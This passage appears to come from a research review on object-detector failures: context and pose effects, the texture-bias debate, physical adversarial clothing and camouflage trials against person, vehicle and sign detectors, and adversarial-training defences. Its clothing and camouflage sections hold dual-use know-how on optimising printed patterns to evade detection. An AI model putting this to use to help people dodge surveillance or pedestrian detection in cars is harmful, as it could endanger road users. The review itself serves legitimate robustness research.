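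Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, caused detection errors without any optimisation. They cut objects out of some COCO photographs and pasted them at many positions in others. In one example, they moved an elephant around a living room. A version of Faster R-CNN missed the elephant at some positions and labelled it a chair at another. The elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and relabel a chair as a couch.

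To find out how common such effects were, they moved pasted objects in small steps across 29 images and compared the boxes for the original objects before and after. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap between old and new boxes fell below 0.5, with lost boxes counting as zero. This happened at 20.6% of positions. But the pasted object often hid part of something else, and the share fell to 4.5% when they discarded those positions. Most of the serious disruption therefore came from occlusion. Long-distance effects were rare, which may also explain why an out-of-context patch hardly changed mAP in Saha and colleagues' test.

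Rosenfeld and colleagues think the main cause is feature interference, in which features from nearby pixels mix with those of the object. They examined a half-hidden cat that YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's bounding box didn't correct the label, but when they also blanked the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

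That example comes from one picture, and the paper lists other possible causes. Cutting and pasting leaves abrupt edges that rarely occur in photographs. Duplicate removal can also spread a local change. If a pasted object makes the detector lose one box, another box that the lost one had suppressed may reappear. Copying an object within the same photograph also caused errors, so the errors did not require unseen combinations of classes.

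Newer detectors also depend on the scene. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tested YOLO26, RF-DETR, D-FINE, Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN. They took COCO photographs with a single labelled object and replaced the background with another natural scene, softening the edges and adjusting the brightness to make the pasting less obvious. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227% across the five detectors, and by 159% for YOLO26. The detectors rarely reported a wrong object in place of a missed one, and false detections fell by 33% to 61%.

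These percentages are relative to the original number of misses, so an increase of 159% would turn 10 misses into about 26. AP changed much less, and YOLO26 kept 93% of its original AP.

Zlotnikov and colleagues measured how well each object fitted its new background with a statistic called normalised pointwise mutual information:

fit = log[P(object and scene) ÷ (P(object) × P(scene))] ÷ −log P(object and scene)

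The value is zero if the object and the scene occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they do so more often. Pizza scores 0.87 in a pizzeria and −0.18 in a Zen garden.

The detectors did best when the pasted object fit the scene moderately well. The share of objects with at least one usable box fell by 22.5% in the fifth of cases with the worst fit, 3.6% in the middle fifth and 9.9% in the fifth with the best fit. If detectors treated the scene as simple evidence for or against a class, misses should become steadily rarer as the fit improves. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about lighting, size and position in familiar scenes, and that a pasted object may violate them.

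The same pattern appeared in unaltered COCO photographs, so pasting can't be the whole cause. Detectors missed objects 29% to 66% more often in the fifth that fit their scenes worst than in the middle fifth, and 8% to 23% more often in the fifth that fit best. However, objects in unusual scenes may also be smaller or more hidden in real photographs.

Among objects that kept a usable box, scores hardly changed. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that an unfamiliar scene prevents detectors from forming a suitable box at all. But they treated any box scoring below 0.01 as absent, so some of these boxes may have existed with scores close to zero. The difference matters little in practice, because lowering the threshold recovered only part of the lost recall.

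They also retrained a YOLO model after adding about 11,000 altered images to COCO, an increase of roughly 9%. Misses on ordinary photographs fell by 9% to 21%, and AP rose slightly. Saha and colleagues' out-of-context training had done far more harm, perhaps because it altered a larger share of the images. The retrained models also produced 22% to 36% more boxes, which may partly explain why they missed fewer objects.

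Position within a scene can matter as much as the type of scene. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes tests of Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for the objects named in a text prompt. Software inserted objects at random places on the road, and the detector's misses clustered in areas that varied from scene to scene. Pedestrians can also be in unusual places, like the woman in the Tempe crash, who was crossing away from a crosswalk.

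### Familiar vehicles at unfamiliar angles

Photographs usually show a bus upright, from the front or side, and at a convenient distance. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 familiar objects, most of them vehicles, at random angles and positions against a plain background. The classifier Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83% of ordinary views of these objects. It correctly labelled the median object in only 3.09% of random poses.

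That widely quoted figure is for a classifier, but Alcorn and colleagues also tested the detector YOLOv3. They used 13 objects that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary views, and tested it on random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and on others that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled. The table gives the percentage of each group that YOLOv3 labelled correctly.

| Object | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
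|---|---|---|
| School bus | 60.0 | 0.3 |
| Moving van | 80.0 | 1.1 |
| Trailer truck | 73.3 | 1.9 |
| Estate car | 100.0 | 17.2 |
| Motor scooter | 60.0 | 28.4 |
| Jeans (as "person") | 96.7 | 69.9 |
| Average of all 13 | 81.0 | 24.5 |

About three quarters of the poses that fooled the classifier also fooled the detector, even though the two models were trained on different datasets. The "person" row is weak evidence about pedestrians, because the object was an empty pair of jeans.

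The experiment doesn't show how often a detector would fail on the road. The random poses include upside-down buses, and Alcorn and colleagues selected the worst poses for the detector test. They also varied the distance, so some objects were very small or too close to fit in the picture. Part of the effect therefore comes from size.

Retraining helped mostly with the objects used in training. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older classifier, on random poses of the 30 objects along with ordinary photographs. Its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, which supports the statistical explanation. But on seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned how those particular 30 objects look from every side, but little about how buses in general look when tilted. Training on more objects per class might have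 helped.

People recognize objects in unusual poses more easily when they have time to look. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports that people with unlimited viewing time clearly outperformed five strong vision networks on rotated objects, although four of the networks had labelled every upright object correctly. This, too, was a test of recognition, not detection.

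*ContextShift* is a cleaner test of how an object's angle affects detectors. Zlotnikov and colleagues rotated one object within its own photograph without changing its size or position, and filled the gap this left in the background. Misses of the rotated objects rose by 94% on average, and the five detectors kept 57% of their average precision (AP). When an object was moved sideways or up and down without being rotated, the detectors kept 94% of their AP.

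### People who kneel or bend

Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured the gaps between poses in street photographs, where people standing still may also differ from walkers in clothes, position or surroundings. Rendered scenes can keep these things constant. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, rendered 200 construction scenes with the same figures first standing and then in poses such as kneeling, squatting and bending. They tested YOLO11s after fine-tuning it on 200 photographs of construction workers.

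The detector found 54.6% of the standing figures and about 17 percentage points fewer in the other poses. Because a kneeling person is also shorter in the image, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the comparison with matched heights, using 130 figures that hardly overlapped anyone else. In this group, the gap was 29 points at the original sizes, 18 when they shrank the standing figures to match, and 25 when they enlarged the posed ones. Height therefore accounted for 5 to 12 of the 29 points, and the rest must come from the changed outline, hidden body parts or something else about the pose.

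The result depends on one small detector with little fine-tuning. Replacing one set of standing figures with another raised recall by 17 points, as much as the change of pose lowered it. A second detector, OWLv2, also did worse on the posed figures overall, but in the group of 130 the difference could have been due to chance.

Agarwal and colleagues also found one way a pose can become rare in training data. Their robotics company uses software to estimate the positions of body joints in its footage and discards uncertain estimates. In four different checks, kneeling and bending people passed this filter only 26% to 66% as often as others. Such poses made up about 2% of the remaining estimates. But YOLO11s wasn't trained on that collection, so the experiment doesn't link the filter to the model's misses.

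### The dispute over texture

In a photograph of an elephant, the outline and the skin both identify the animal. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated these cues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by using software to give the shape of one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for the classifier ResNet-50 and between 17% and 43% for three other classifiers.

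Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the textures in ImageNet with the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. After training on these images, the same network chose the shape 81% of the time. Its original preference for texture must therefore have come largely from the training images.

Their one test with a detector gave a less clear result. They used differently trained versions of ResNet-50 as the backbone of Faster R-CNN and measured mAP on PASCAL VOC. The ordinary backbone scored 70.7, one trained only on restyled pictures scored 70.6, and one trained on both original and restyled pictures and then fine-tuned on the originals scored 75.1. A stronger preference for shape was evidently not enough to improve detection, although the backbone trained only on restyled pictures was also worse at recognising ordinary photographs, which could have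 masked a benefit.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding and criticise the test. The "texture" in the mixed images also contained colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more area than the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

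*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second criticism. Removing background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled pictures did.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of putting two cues in conflict. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They also smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

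| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. But by their own measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffling left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling would therefore be expected to reduce accuracy more, even if both cues mattered equally. Smoothing also reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's by only 2%, so texture still mattered more to the network than to people.

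Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both approaches in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. When they showed people the original mixed images, agreement was 0.29 for the texture and 0.73 for the shape, where 1 is complete agreement. They also object to measuring preference as a ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same result as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

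In their own test, Kim and colleagues showed the network shape and texture in separate images and recorded how highly it ranked the correct label. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost balanced, compared with 0.77 in the original test. That balance may partly reflect their choice of classes, which included ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries.

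The two sides disagree about which cue matters most, but both find that it depends on the training data. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 the same way on different kinds of images, it relied more on texture for aerial and satellite images and more on colour for medical ones. The statistics of the training images explain this better than a fixed preference built into the network would.

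Apart from the test with Faster R-CNN, all this evidence comes from classifiers, and none of it concerns pedestrians in particular. The dispute may matter less for patterned clothing, because a print leaves the outline of the body mostly intact but changes both the texture and the small contours inside it, so it could mislead a detector that relies on either.

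## Trials with printed clothing in front of real cameras

After Thys and colleagues filmed people holding a printed patch, other researchers printed patterns on shirts and counted how often detectors missed the wearers. The patterns worked much less often on shirts than in digital tests, though later garments have narrowed the gap.

### From the screen to the camera

A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and cloth alters many of the colours it does print. Cloth also folds as the wearer moves. The camera records the pattern with fewer pixels when the wearer walks away, and part of the pattern goes out of view when the wearer turns. Sun and shade change the pattern's brightness and contrast.

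*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) used paper dolls to test which of these changes does the most damage. The researchers printed 20 photographs, laid paper patterns on the figures and photographed the result. The patterns worked only slightly better than on full-size posters, even though the flat prints had no folds and their colours were accurate. The researchers therefore attribute most of the lost effectiveness to the camera, which divides the scene into pixels, processes the image and compresses it.

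Researchers prepare a pattern for such changes by averaging over them, a method known as expectation over transformation. Software applies random changes of size, angle, brightness and so on, and the optimisation looks for

the minimum over δ of the average of s(t(x, δ))

where t is one random combination of changes and s, x and δ again stand for the score, the image and the pattern. Suppose one pattern lowers the score to 0.05 from the front but leaves it at 0.80 in two other views, for an average of 0.55. Another gives 0.35 in all three views. An optimisation that used only the front view would choose the first pattern. Averaging favours the second, which hides the wearer in every view at a threshold of 0.4.

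The pattern that works best in digital tests may not work best when printed on cloth. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared a finely detailed pattern with a smoother one. The detailed pattern fooled YOLOv2 in 82% of digital frames but only 51% of frames showing the printed shirt. The smoother pattern's success rate fell less, from 74% to 57%, probably because the camera lost less of the pattern.

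### The first shirts

Xu and colleagues filmed two or three people walking together, one of them in a printed T-shirt. The test used 24 videos, with 928 frames in total, and a confidence threshold of 0.7. At that threshold, both detectors found more than 97% of people in normal clothing. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the shirt prevented the detector from finding its wearer.

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
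|---|---|---|
| Made with the 2019 patch method | 18 | 14 |
| Averaged over views, without folds | 37 | 26 |
| Averaged over views and folds | 57 | 47 |

All three patterns were the same size, so the differences must come from their content. Simulating the folds of cloth added about 20 points. But Wu and colleagues found that simulated folds made their patterns worse, and suggest that the extra variation made the optimisation too difficult.

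The shirt worked best within 4 metres of the camera and 20 degrees of a front view. It succeeded in 63% of frames when the wearer ran in place but only 32% when the wearer sat, which hid part of the print. Covering much of the pattern with a hand could also make it fail. Hiding the print made the wearer easier to detect even though it also hid more of the body, as we would expect if the shirt worked mainly by supplying misleading evidence rather than by removing evidence of a person.

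Wu and colleagues took 360 photographs of a person in printed sweatshirts at ten locations. The best designs hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not transfer well to other detectors. When a detector did find the wearer, it often reported several fragmentary boxes instead of one, which lowered average precision (AP) further than missed detections alone would have.

For their posters, they used a better control than random noise. They held the YOLOv2 pattern upside down, which kept its size, colours, contrast and shapes, and it performed poorly. The pattern looks equally bold and strange either way up, so this result is evidence against boldness or unfamiliarity as the cause of the detection failures, as are the laboratory patterns that worked on one detector but not another.

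A digital test also included part of a painting by Georges Seurat that looks similar to the YOLOv2 pattern. YOLOv2's AP for people was 63.6 without a patch, 48.0 with a grey one, 43.4 with the painting and 10.7 with the optimised pattern. The grey patch therefore lowered AP about 30% as much as the optimised pattern did. On one version of Faster R-CNN, it lowered AP about half as much as the strongest pattern. The patches had roughly the proportions of a torso, and covering that much of the body evidently removes a good deal of the information a detector uses, though the pattern lowers AP further.

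Wu and colleagues trained a second copy of YOLOv2 from scratch. The pattern made for the original lowered the copy's AP from 62.7 to 7.5, so its effect can't depend on a quirk in one set of weights. By the test that Crawford and colleagues used for classifiers, the pattern exploits learned features rather than a bug. Patterns optimised on COCO photographs also worked on detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, whereas most later transfer tests didn't try a different training dataset. Both results support the statistical explanation, although they come from digital images.

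### Patterns that work from every side

When someone wearing a single patch on the chest turns, the camera captures only a distorted part of it. To address this, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, optimised a repeating texture so that any sufficiently large piece should fool the detector.

Three people wore the clothes and turned slowly 2 metres from a camera, once indoors and once outdoors, which produced 192 frames per garment. Hu and colleagues averaged the success rate over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so the result does not depend on a single threshold. The T-shirt hid its wearers from YOLOv2 74% of the time, compared with 9% for a repeating texture of random colours. The T-shirt almost always worked from the front and back, but less often from the side, where less of the fabric faced the camera.

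Indoors, a dress succeeded 89% of the time and a skirt only 29%. Success also fell with distance, from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at 7 metres. Seven metres is still close for a street camera and very close for a car.

Transfer between detectors was uneven. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the detector each T-shirt was made for on the left.

| Made for | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
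|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74.3 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 51.8 | 70.1 | 1.4 | 45.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.7 | 23.7 | 93.0 | 90.0 |

The shirt made for YOLOv2 never fooled Faster R-CNN, but the shirt made for Faster R-CNN fooled YOLOv2 more than half the time. In the digital tests by Wu and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, transfer was stronger in the opposite direction. Which direction is stronger therefore seems to depend on the pattern and the test as well as on the designs of the two detectors.

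YOLOv3 has separate outputs for small, medium and large objects, and the optimisation probably worked mainly against the outputs for medium objects. The people in the videos were too large for those outputs, so Hu and colleagues halved the size of the images for the YOLOv3 figures. A pattern can thus work against one part of a detector but not against another part that handles the same person at a different distance.

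### Full outfits and continuous video

Newer trials use clothing that covers more of the body. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, had two people turn in a circle while wearing a printed shirt and trousers. Faster R-CNN missed them in 96.09% of the frames (the abstract gives 96.06%). All the rates in the results table are multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 frames.

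They repeated the test with nine defences, including filters that look for patches and a detector with adversarial training. The same outfit succeeded in 64.84% to 98.44% of frames. An earlier outfit, optimised only against the undefended detector, had fooled the adversarially trained one in 5.47% of frames. The new outfit fooled it in 64.84% because it was also optimised against that detector. Two of the filters seem to have had no effect, since the success rates of all four outfits tested were exactly the same as without a defence.

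The outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time from the front against every defence, but worked least well from the side. Zhang and colleagues tested a random texture only digitally. Faster R-CNN's AP was 88.52 with that texture and 0.03 with the pattern optimised against the detector. A printed version of the random texture would probably have had little effect too, since Hu and colleagues' T-shirt with a random pattern never fooled Faster R-CNN.

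Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, measured success both in single frames and over whole clips. They optimised a shirt, trousers and hat over whole simulated walks, using a cloth simulator to model the folds. They gave higher-scoring frames more weight, so a frame scored at 0.9 counted about five times as much as one at 0.1. They then filmed clips of about three seconds and tested them on YOLOv3.

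| Version | Frames missed (%) | Clips missed throughout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 94.7 | 73.6 |
| Printed | 86.2 | 39.6 |
| Printed, without the hat | 61.7 | 12.5 |
| Printed, without whole-walk optimisation | 71.3 | 4.2 |

The printed outfit therefore failed at least once in about 60% of the clips, and a system that raises an alarm after one detection would have detected the wearer. The two columns also count misses differently. A frame counts as missed if either the score or the overlap with the person is too low, whereas a clip counts only if both stay low throughout.

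The misses must come in long runs. If each of the 180 frames in a clip had an independent 86.2% chance of a miss, the detector would almost never miss the wearer in every frame of a clip. Some combinations of angle and background probably hide the wearer continuously, while others do not.

The printed outfit also worked against detectors it was not made for, in 84% of frames with YOLOv8 and 63% with Deformable DETR. But the results for real video include no comparison with ordinary clothing, and the camera looked down at about 65 degrees. In the digital tests, the success rate of even the weakest rival method rose from 7% at 40 degrees to 53% at 70 degrees. YOLOv3 may miss many people from steep angles, whatever they wear.

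*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, testing volunteers in optimised, random-pattern or ordinary clothing in front of a thermal camera. Indoors, YOLOv9 missed 80% of people in the optimised clothes, 27% in the random pattern and 7% in ordinary clothes. Outdoors, the figures were 77%, 23% and 8%. A random thermal pattern may hide some people by breaking up the warm body shape that the detector uses as evidence. In both settings, the optimised pattern raised the miss rate by more than 50 percentage points over the random one.

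Clothing can also fool detectors that combine visible and thermal cameras. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, made clothing that alters both images at once. It evaded detection 99.6% of the time in simulation and 71.0% in real-world tests, averaged over several ways of merging the two images.

Current detectors are also vulnerable. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a camouflage outfit against ten detectors, including YOLO26, and reported an average success rate of 86.2% in digital tests. They also printed the outfit and found it effective at various distances and angles.

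### Patterns on cars

Cars don't fold as clothing does, but painting a full-size one is expensive, so researchers often use models. In *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024), researchers covered a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5 with printed patterns and photographed each version 100 times. Their own pattern reduced AP by up to 66.7% on the detector SSD and left Faster R-CNN with an AP of 0.529. Four earlier camouflage patterns, also optimised for vehicles, had much less effect on Faster R-CNN.

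Photographs of scale models may exaggerate how well camouflage would work on a road. In *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), the camera stood 5 or 10 centimetres from 1:12 models, equivalent to 0.6 or 1.2 metres from a full-size car. The researchers did, however, take 4,032 pictures across sunshine, shadow and darkness, and they included an unpainted model.

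Tests on vehicles especially need a control that covers the vehicle with a plain patch. In digital tests by Wu and colleagues, a pattern optimised to hide people lowered AP for cars from 86.5 to 10.7, but a grey patch alone lowered it to 19.6. For motorbikes, AP fell from 81.4 to 12.3 with the pattern and to 15.9 with grey. Most of the pattern's apparent transfer from people to vehicles therefore came from hiding parts of the vehicle. An unpainted car can't reveal this effect because its windows, lights and edges stay visible.

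### Road signs in realistic light

The largest test of realistic conditions, the 2023 benchmark *REAP*, used traffic signs. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues labelled 14,651 signs in street photographs from around the world and worked out how a patch would look on each, given its angle and lighting. They checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch.

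The table gives the percentage of signs that each detector missed or misclassified. DINO is a transformer detector, and YOLOF is a one-pass model. The small patch measures 10 × 10 inches, the medium one is 10 × 20, and the large one is two medium patches.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 |
| Small | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Medium | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 |
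| Large | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less dangerous than earlier work suggested. Small and medium patches failed on most signs, raising the miss rate by only 11 to 24 percentage points, but large patches made the detectors miss at least half of the signs. Hingun and colleagues discount the large patches because people would notice them, but a patterned outfit is just as conspicuous.

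Unrealistic rendering had inflated the earlier results. In a simpler version of the benchmark with 11 kinds of sign, the small patch fooled Faster R-CNN on 73% of artificial signs but only 39% of signs in real photographs. Lighting mattered more than angle, and leaving out the software's adjustment for it raised the success rate by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF.

The attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been, because the main test allowed only five photographs for optimising each patch. The simpler version allowed 50, and the medium patch then succeeded on 56% of signs with Faster R-CNN. The two tests also used different kinds of sign, so the number of photographs may not explain the whole difference. Adversarial training helped some detectors more than others. With the large patch, the retrained DINO missed 3.6% of signs and the retrained YOLOF missed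 57.7%.

Size and distance probably explain the contrast with clothing. An outfit covers most of the body, and the wearers in these trials usually stood 2 to 4 metres from the camera. An adult 3 metres away appears ten times as tall in the image as one 30 metres away. The photographers in *REAP* took pictures of signs from various distances. None of the clothing trials above tested a pedestrian at the distances where a moving car must start braking.

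### Simon Weckert's shirt

Weckert designed his shirt in response to a police project at Kottbusser Tor, a square in Berlin where software analyses the behaviour of passers-by. In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) says he trained the pattern with Hu and colleagues' open-source software and tested it on YOLO models. He shows the result in photographs and video, without success rates or a control garment, so the work is a demonstration rather than a trial.

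In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026), a reporter, describes testing the shirt for 404 Media. A camera's software had drawn a box labelled "PERSON" around him. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. He did not report wearing the shirt. A shirt held up to the camera can lie flatter than one on a moving body, and it also hides whatever is behind it. Holding up an ordinary shirt in the same way would have shown how much of the effect came from covering him.

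Weckert says that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and the trials support him on each point. Hu and colleagues' shirt, designed to fool YOLOv2, never fooled Faster R-CNN and worked less well from far away or from the side. Xu and colleagues' success rate against YOLOv2 fell from 64% indoors to 47% outdoors, a drop they attribute to changes such as lighting.

Weckert makes no claim about the Berlin police system, because the authorities have not disclosed which software it uses. A pattern that works on one YOLO model may work much less well on another. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that Hu and colleagues' repeating texture succeeded 39% of the time on YOLOv8 and 12% on YOLOv9. Weckert told Koebler that he plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO.

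His explanation of the shirt goes beyond the claim that detectors learn what people statistically look like. He told Dezeen that saturated colours strongly activate the early layers, while overlapping shapes break up the outline so that the detector can't join the parts into one figure. The pattern, he said, overwhelms the weaker statistical signal for a person.

Most of the controls support the idea that the print gives the detector misleading evidence. Clothes with optimised prints were far better at evading detection than clothes with random ones, and hiding part of the print made the wearer easier to detect. Wu and colleagues also mapped YOLOv2's objectness scores across photographs and found that the scores dropped where the pattern was.

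The trials give less support to the part about colours and outlines. An upside-down poster has the same colours and shapes as an upright one, and a texture of random colours also breaks up the figure, yet both worked poorly. Removing the hat from Zhou and colleagues' outfit lowered its success by 25 points, and they suggest that the head is an important cue. That would fit Weckert's emphasis on the head-and-shoulders silhouette, but removing the hat also removed some of the optimised pattern. Testing a plain hat of the same shape would help separate the two explanations.

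## What retraining and filtering reveal about the cause

If detectors fail because their training data lacked certain images, adding those images should help, but less so against patterns unlike the ones added. Every defence against adversarial patterns thus tests the statistical explanation. Results from out-of-context training supported it for patches placed away from the person. For patterns worn on the body, researchers mainly retrain the detector or filter the image before detection.

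### Training on the worst pattern

Adversarial training repeats two steps. The program first keeps the weights fixed and searches for the change to a training image that raises the loss most. It then keeps the change fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, which still has its correct boxes. With L for the loss, x for the image and δ for the change, the program looks for the weights that minimise

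the average over x of [the maximum of L(x + δ) over every permitted δ]

Adversarial training has to search for new attacks after each weight update, because the updated detector has new weaknesses. The result also depends on which image changes the search allows. *LipSSD* (2026) points out that adversarial training for detectors usually uses one kind of attack with one size limit, so the protection may not extend to other kinds or sizes of attack.

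Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, tried to get past this limit by combining two kinds of change. The first is a patch, and each labelled object has a 50% chance of getting one. The software puts the patch at a random point in the object's box, since a fixed position would tell the detector where the box is. It then divides the patch into 64 squares, measures how strongly the loss responds to the pixels in each, and keeps the 32 with the strongest response. Pixel values in those squares can change by up to 64 brightness levels out of 255. The second change covers the whole image but moves each value by at most 4 levels, too little for people to see.

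To save time, each round of backpropagation updates both the changes and the weights, so the search for the worst pattern is only approximate. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD, an earlier method that uses only the invisible changes.

Li and colleagues trained detectors on COCO and tested them on people with three patterns: the 2019 patch, the repeating clothing texture by Hu and colleagues, and a clothing texture that imitates ordinary camouflage. Neither texture was used in training, and both cover far more of the body than the training patches do. The attacker had full access to each defended detector and optimised new patterns against it. The table gives AP for people in per cent. The patch was tested on INRIA photographs and the clothes on a computer-generated person.

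| Training of Faster R-CNN | INRIA, no patch | 2019 patch | Generated person, ordinary clothes | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Invisible changes (AdvOD) | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Performance on clean INRIA images fell by 0.8 points, and AP on the generated person rose. Li and colleagues give no clean-image figure for COCO's full set of classes, where the drop could be larger. They also ran the detector on four videos of people in real adversarial clothes and report that it found the wearers in most frames, but they give no counts.

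Retraining clearly helped, but exposure to patches alone does not explain the gain. When Li and colleagues trained with only patches, AP was 35.4 against the 2019 patch and below 2 against both textures, about the same as with ordinary training. Adding the invisible changes raised AP to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5, and selecting the most sensitive squares produced most of the remaining gain against the textures.

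Training with larger patches, which resemble clothing more closely, made the detector perform worse. In a version with 16 squares, doubling the patch width lowered AP against the repeating texture from 50.8 to 24.6. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches destroy too much information about the object for the detector to learn from it.

Fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues define them, are a better explanation for these results than a simple shortage of people in patterned clothing in the training data, which can't account for them. Invisible changes make such features unreliable during training, so the detector learns to depend on them less, and a clothing pattern that exploits the same features works less well.

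The other two detectors complicate this explanation. FCOS is a one-pass model and DN-DETR is a transformer.

| Detector and training | 2019 patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, invisible changes | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, invisible changes | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
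| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Training on invisible changes alone made FCOS more vulnerable to the 2019 patch and gave DN-DETR no protection against either texture. If fragile features were the whole cause, this training should have helped in all these cases. The experiment included no YOLO models because PBCAT starts from an adversarially trained backbone, and none was available for the YOLO designs.

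As predicted, the unfamiliar clothes hurt the retrained Faster R-CNN more than the patch did, lowering its AP by 32 and 36 points, compared with 18 for the patch. But the clothes also cover more of the body and had done more damage before retraining, so the difference doesn't show how much their unfamiliarity mattered.

### How varied are effective patches?

A modest training set could cover most effective patches if they were all variations on a few designs. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Traversing the subspace of adversarial patches*, examined 375 patches optimised against YOLOv7-tiny, a small YOLO model. They used principal component analysis, which finds a set of basic images E₁, E₂ and so on, such that a weighted sum of them comes close to any patch in the collection:

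patch ≈ λ₁E₁ + λ₂E₂ + … + λ₆₄E₆₄

Each patch then reduces to 64 weights. On INRIA, the detector's mAP was 0.96 without patches, 0.84 with grey squares, 0.57 with the original patches and 0.70 with copies rebuilt from the 64 weights. The copies kept about half of the extra drop in mAP that the original patches caused compared with grey squares. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, reduced each patch to two numbers and kept about 40% of that extra drop.

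These patches vary much less than their pixels would allow, although the fine detail lost in compression evidently matters. But they all came from one detector and five optimisation settings, and patches with the same settings tended to cluster. The two numbers may mostly indicate which cluster a patch belongs to. The result shows that one kind of search repeatedly produces similar patches, but it does not show how many other designs would work.

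Bayer and colleagues then trained copies of YOLOv7-tiny from scratch on CrowdHuman, a large set of photographs of people. In most versions, a quarter of the people had a patch. The table gives mAP on INRIA, multiplied by 100.

| Patches used in training | No patch | Grey squares | The 375 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 85 | 84 |
| One patch | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Ten patches | 84 | 72 | 95 |
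| Samples from the 64 components | 83 | 69 | 93 |
| Samples from the autoencoder | 88 | 77 | 95 |

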